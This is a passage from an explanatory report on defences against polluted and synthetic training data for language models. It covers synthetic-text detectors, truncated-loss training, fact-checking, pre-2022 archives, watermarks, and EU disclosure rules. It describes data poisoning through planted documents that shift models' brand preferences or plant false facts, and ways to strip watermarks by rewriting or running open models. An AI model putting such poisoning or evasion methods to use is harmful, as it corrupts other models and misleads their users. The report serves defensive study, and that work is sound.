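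The tests were tiny. In one, Myakala and colleagues built 36 corpora of 20 documents each from a few clean sentences and repetitive templates, all written by hand. The score tracked the share of templates well (a rank correlation of 0.930), but vocabulary variety alone tracked it better (0.969). In another, they compared 12 human documents with 12 from each of four models, none larger than 135 million parameters. When the scoring excluded the generating model's family, a machine-written document scored higher than a human one 82% to 96% of the time.

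The false alarm rate depended on how the researchers set the threshold. A simple method meant to flag 5% of clean documents flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones. Setting the threshold from a separate sample of 100 documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% for every type of text. Most of these documents came from templates, so the rates could differ for real contracts and medical notes.

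The researchers then tested whether removing suspect shards helps a model learn. They mixed eight invented facts into 37 shards, at a contamination rate of 70%, and fine-tuned a small model. With nothing removed, the model learned seven or eight of the facts, so removing shards could hardly improve the result. Removing 75% of the shards made it lose two facts, because SynthSentry was then discarding good documents.

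Running the three scoring models took about 3,700 to 7,000 processor core-hours per billion tokens, or 37 to 70 million for ten trillion tokens. The setup was deliberately basic, and using the models only on borderline shards cut the computing time by about 62%. SynthSentry is also not designed to resist deliberate deception. A few hundred planted documents scattered across a large corpus would barely change its averages.

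### Changing the training method

*ForTIFAI* describes a way to keep machine-written text in the corpus but learn less from it. Models assign high probability to text they generated themselves, so the method sets the loss to zero for any token to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. At that threshold, a token with a probability of 0.95 contributes no loss, where it would normally contribute 0.05, and a token with a probability of 0.5 still contributes 0.69.

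The researchers tested this on Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters. Over six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. They asked the models to choose between true and false continuations of Wikipedia passages, where guessing would score 50%. After the final stage, Llama scored 71.4% with the new loss and 69.2% with the ordinary one, while Gemma scored 69.7% and 68.1%, respectively.

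The paper's abstract gives a more impressive figure, that models tolerated over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse. It comes from questions about the first batch of text, which the models had rewritten at every stage. The researchers defined failure as accuracy below 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Llama failed between the first and second rewrites with the ordinary loss, and after about three with the new one. The 2.3 is therefore a ratio of rounds of rewriting before failure, and doesn't show how large a share of synthetic text a corpus can safely contain. The paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

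This loss could make false claims more influential. In the simplified case from the opening section, 99 sentences name Paris as the capital of France and one names Berlin, so ordinary training gives Paris a probability of 99%. With a threshold of 0.9, the Paris sentences stop affecting training once the model gives Paris a probability of 90%, but the Berlin sentence still counts in full. The probability of Paris would therefore stay near 90%. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it suggests developers should test for the effect before using such a loss on web text.

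Other researchers have sought a filter that provably prevents collapse. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, treat repeated training as a random walk away from the truth. Their filter selects data that pulls the model back. In one dimension, and before new random error, each round must satisfy

new error² ≤ (1 − c) × old error²

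where c is between 0 and 1 and grows with the error. If c is 0.2, the squared error falls by at least 20%. When this condition holds, they prove that the chance of an error above any chosen size shrinks towards zero.

According to the abstract, this holds even if the amount of data per round stays constant. But the proof also assumes that the random error shrinks to zero over successive rounds, which normally requires more data each round. The datasets in the reported tests grew too.

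Han and colleagues tested the filter on simulated points from normal distributions with up to 25 dimensions, not on text. To train it, they labelled the points closest to the true average as good, which required knowing the true average. A developer who already knew which claims in a corpus were true could check them without the filter.

### Checking the claims themselves

Fact-checking is the only filter that directly targets falsehood, and it works on both human and machine errors. The New York team used its medical knowledge graph to check models' answers, but the graph could in principle screen training documents too.

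Fact-checking software first has to work out what a document claims, and this step caused most of the errors in Dong and colleagues' work at Google. It must also separate articles that repeat a false claim from articles that debunk it, since both use the same terms, such as "bixonimania".

Small error rates add up over a whole document. A checker that wrongly rejects 1% of true claims will flag about 5% of accurate documents that make five claims each. Missing references are a harder problem. Dropping every claim that the reference database can't confirm removes new discoveries and local news, but keeping those claims lets in newly invented diseases. Claim checking therefore makes most sense for subjects such as drug doses, where good reference works exist and errors can do serious harm.

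### Archives from before mass generation

Developers can do without detectors of machine-generated text by using pages that a crawler saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They should rely on the date of the crawl, because few pages carry a publication date and a site can put any date on a new page. They also need the saved text, because downloading the same addresses today would bring in whatever has replaced it, including text from anyone who has bought an expired domain.

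An old archive excludes almost all chatbot text and every later hoax, including bixonimania. But it keeps older human errors, such as the Facebook posts about 183 arsonists, and contains nothing about later events. The evidence for archives is indirect, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments on keeping the original data didn't measure truthfulness.

Developers can also use archives for comparison, as SynthSentry does with its reference sample. This will get harder as human writing changes, because new subjects and expressions can look abnormal next to text from 2021.

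### Watermarks

A watermark lets a developer recognise text its model wrote without relying on style. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method with the phrase "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number would normally settle the choice, but a watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

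Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on some live Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

Detection needs enough text. Suppose each free choice is between two equally good words, so that unmarked text matches the key half the time. Twenty matches out of 20 would happen by chance about once in a million times. If someone then rewrites half of those choices at random, about 15 will still match, but unmarked text does at least that well 2% of the time. A developer who set the threshold at 15 would wrongly flag 20,000 of every million unmarked pages. With 200 choices, the same editing would leave about 150 matches, which is practically impossible by chance, so the mark can still be detected in long documents after a lot of editing.

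Factual writing is harder to watermark because it leaves fewer choices of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't affect the choice. Short text, such as Graf and colleagues' planted comments, is also hard to watermark. A complete rewrite removes the mark, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to leave it out.

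Anthropic's key detects only Claude's text, so a developer would need access to every company's detector to find all watermarked text. Each developer can at least look for its own model's output. A watermark also doesn't show where the facts in a text came from. If Claude translates an accurate newspaper article, the whole translation carries the watermark, and a filter that deleted it would remove a journalist's reporting.

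### European marking rules

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applies from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December to systems already on the market. By the end of July, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission.

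Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI is adding one to ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and letting customers who build on its models opt in. A content farm outside the EU could therefore still publish large amounts of unmarked text. OpenAI's tests also found that editing can weaken its mark.

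The invisible mark is separate from a label that readers can see, and neither indicates whether an article is true. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that a publisher can still run a fully AI-written article without a label, because the rules exempt text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

### What developers disclose

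The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

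AIAL grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. Small open projects do best, and the largest companies mostly get Cs and Ds:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

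The summaries omit the details an outsider would need to look for polluted sources. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so outsiders could not check whether a particular hoax was in the data. The summaries were also vague about synthetic data and filtering. Microsoft, for instance, described steps it "may use" to filter illegal content.

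Training data disclosures under a Californian law have been similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). By contrast, the open Dolma 3 pipeline let Graf and colleagues measure what each filter removed. Attackers can also use an open pipeline to test their text against its filters.

### Prevention or repair

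Filtering can stop a model from learning falsehoods that nobody has noticed. To repair a model after training, developers must know which claim is false, and the repair can leave the model unable to use the corrected facts, as in one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments. They also have to repeat the repair for each false claim, whereas a good filter works on many at once.

Removing most of the planted text may not remove most of its effect. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, cutting planted text from 0.1% to 0.001% of tokens reduced the shift towards the planted brands by only about two-fifths, while ordinary post-training removed most of the shift at either level. But that text expressed mild brand preferences, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that false factual comparisons survived post-training. Developers need both to remove planted text and to post-train, and should test for specific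 false claims after each step.

Few of these defenses have had a test at the scale of a leading model:

| Defense | Largest relevant test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, duplicate and quality filters | Dolma 3's filters on archived web pages | How much planted text survived |
| SynthSentry (Myakala and colleagues) | Small corpora, with text from models of up to 135 million parameters | Detection of synthetic text |
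| Truncated loss (*ForTIFAI*) | Models with about a billion parameters, over six stages | Knowledge and general skills |
| Filter with a convergence guarantee (Han and colleagues) | Simulated numbers in up to 25 dimensions | Distance from the true average |
| SynthID-Text watermark | Live Gemini traffic | Users' ratings of the text |

Developers already run ordinary filters on web-scale corpora, and products with millions of users now include watermarks. But none of the tests in the table compared the truthfulness of two leading models, one trained with the defense and one without.
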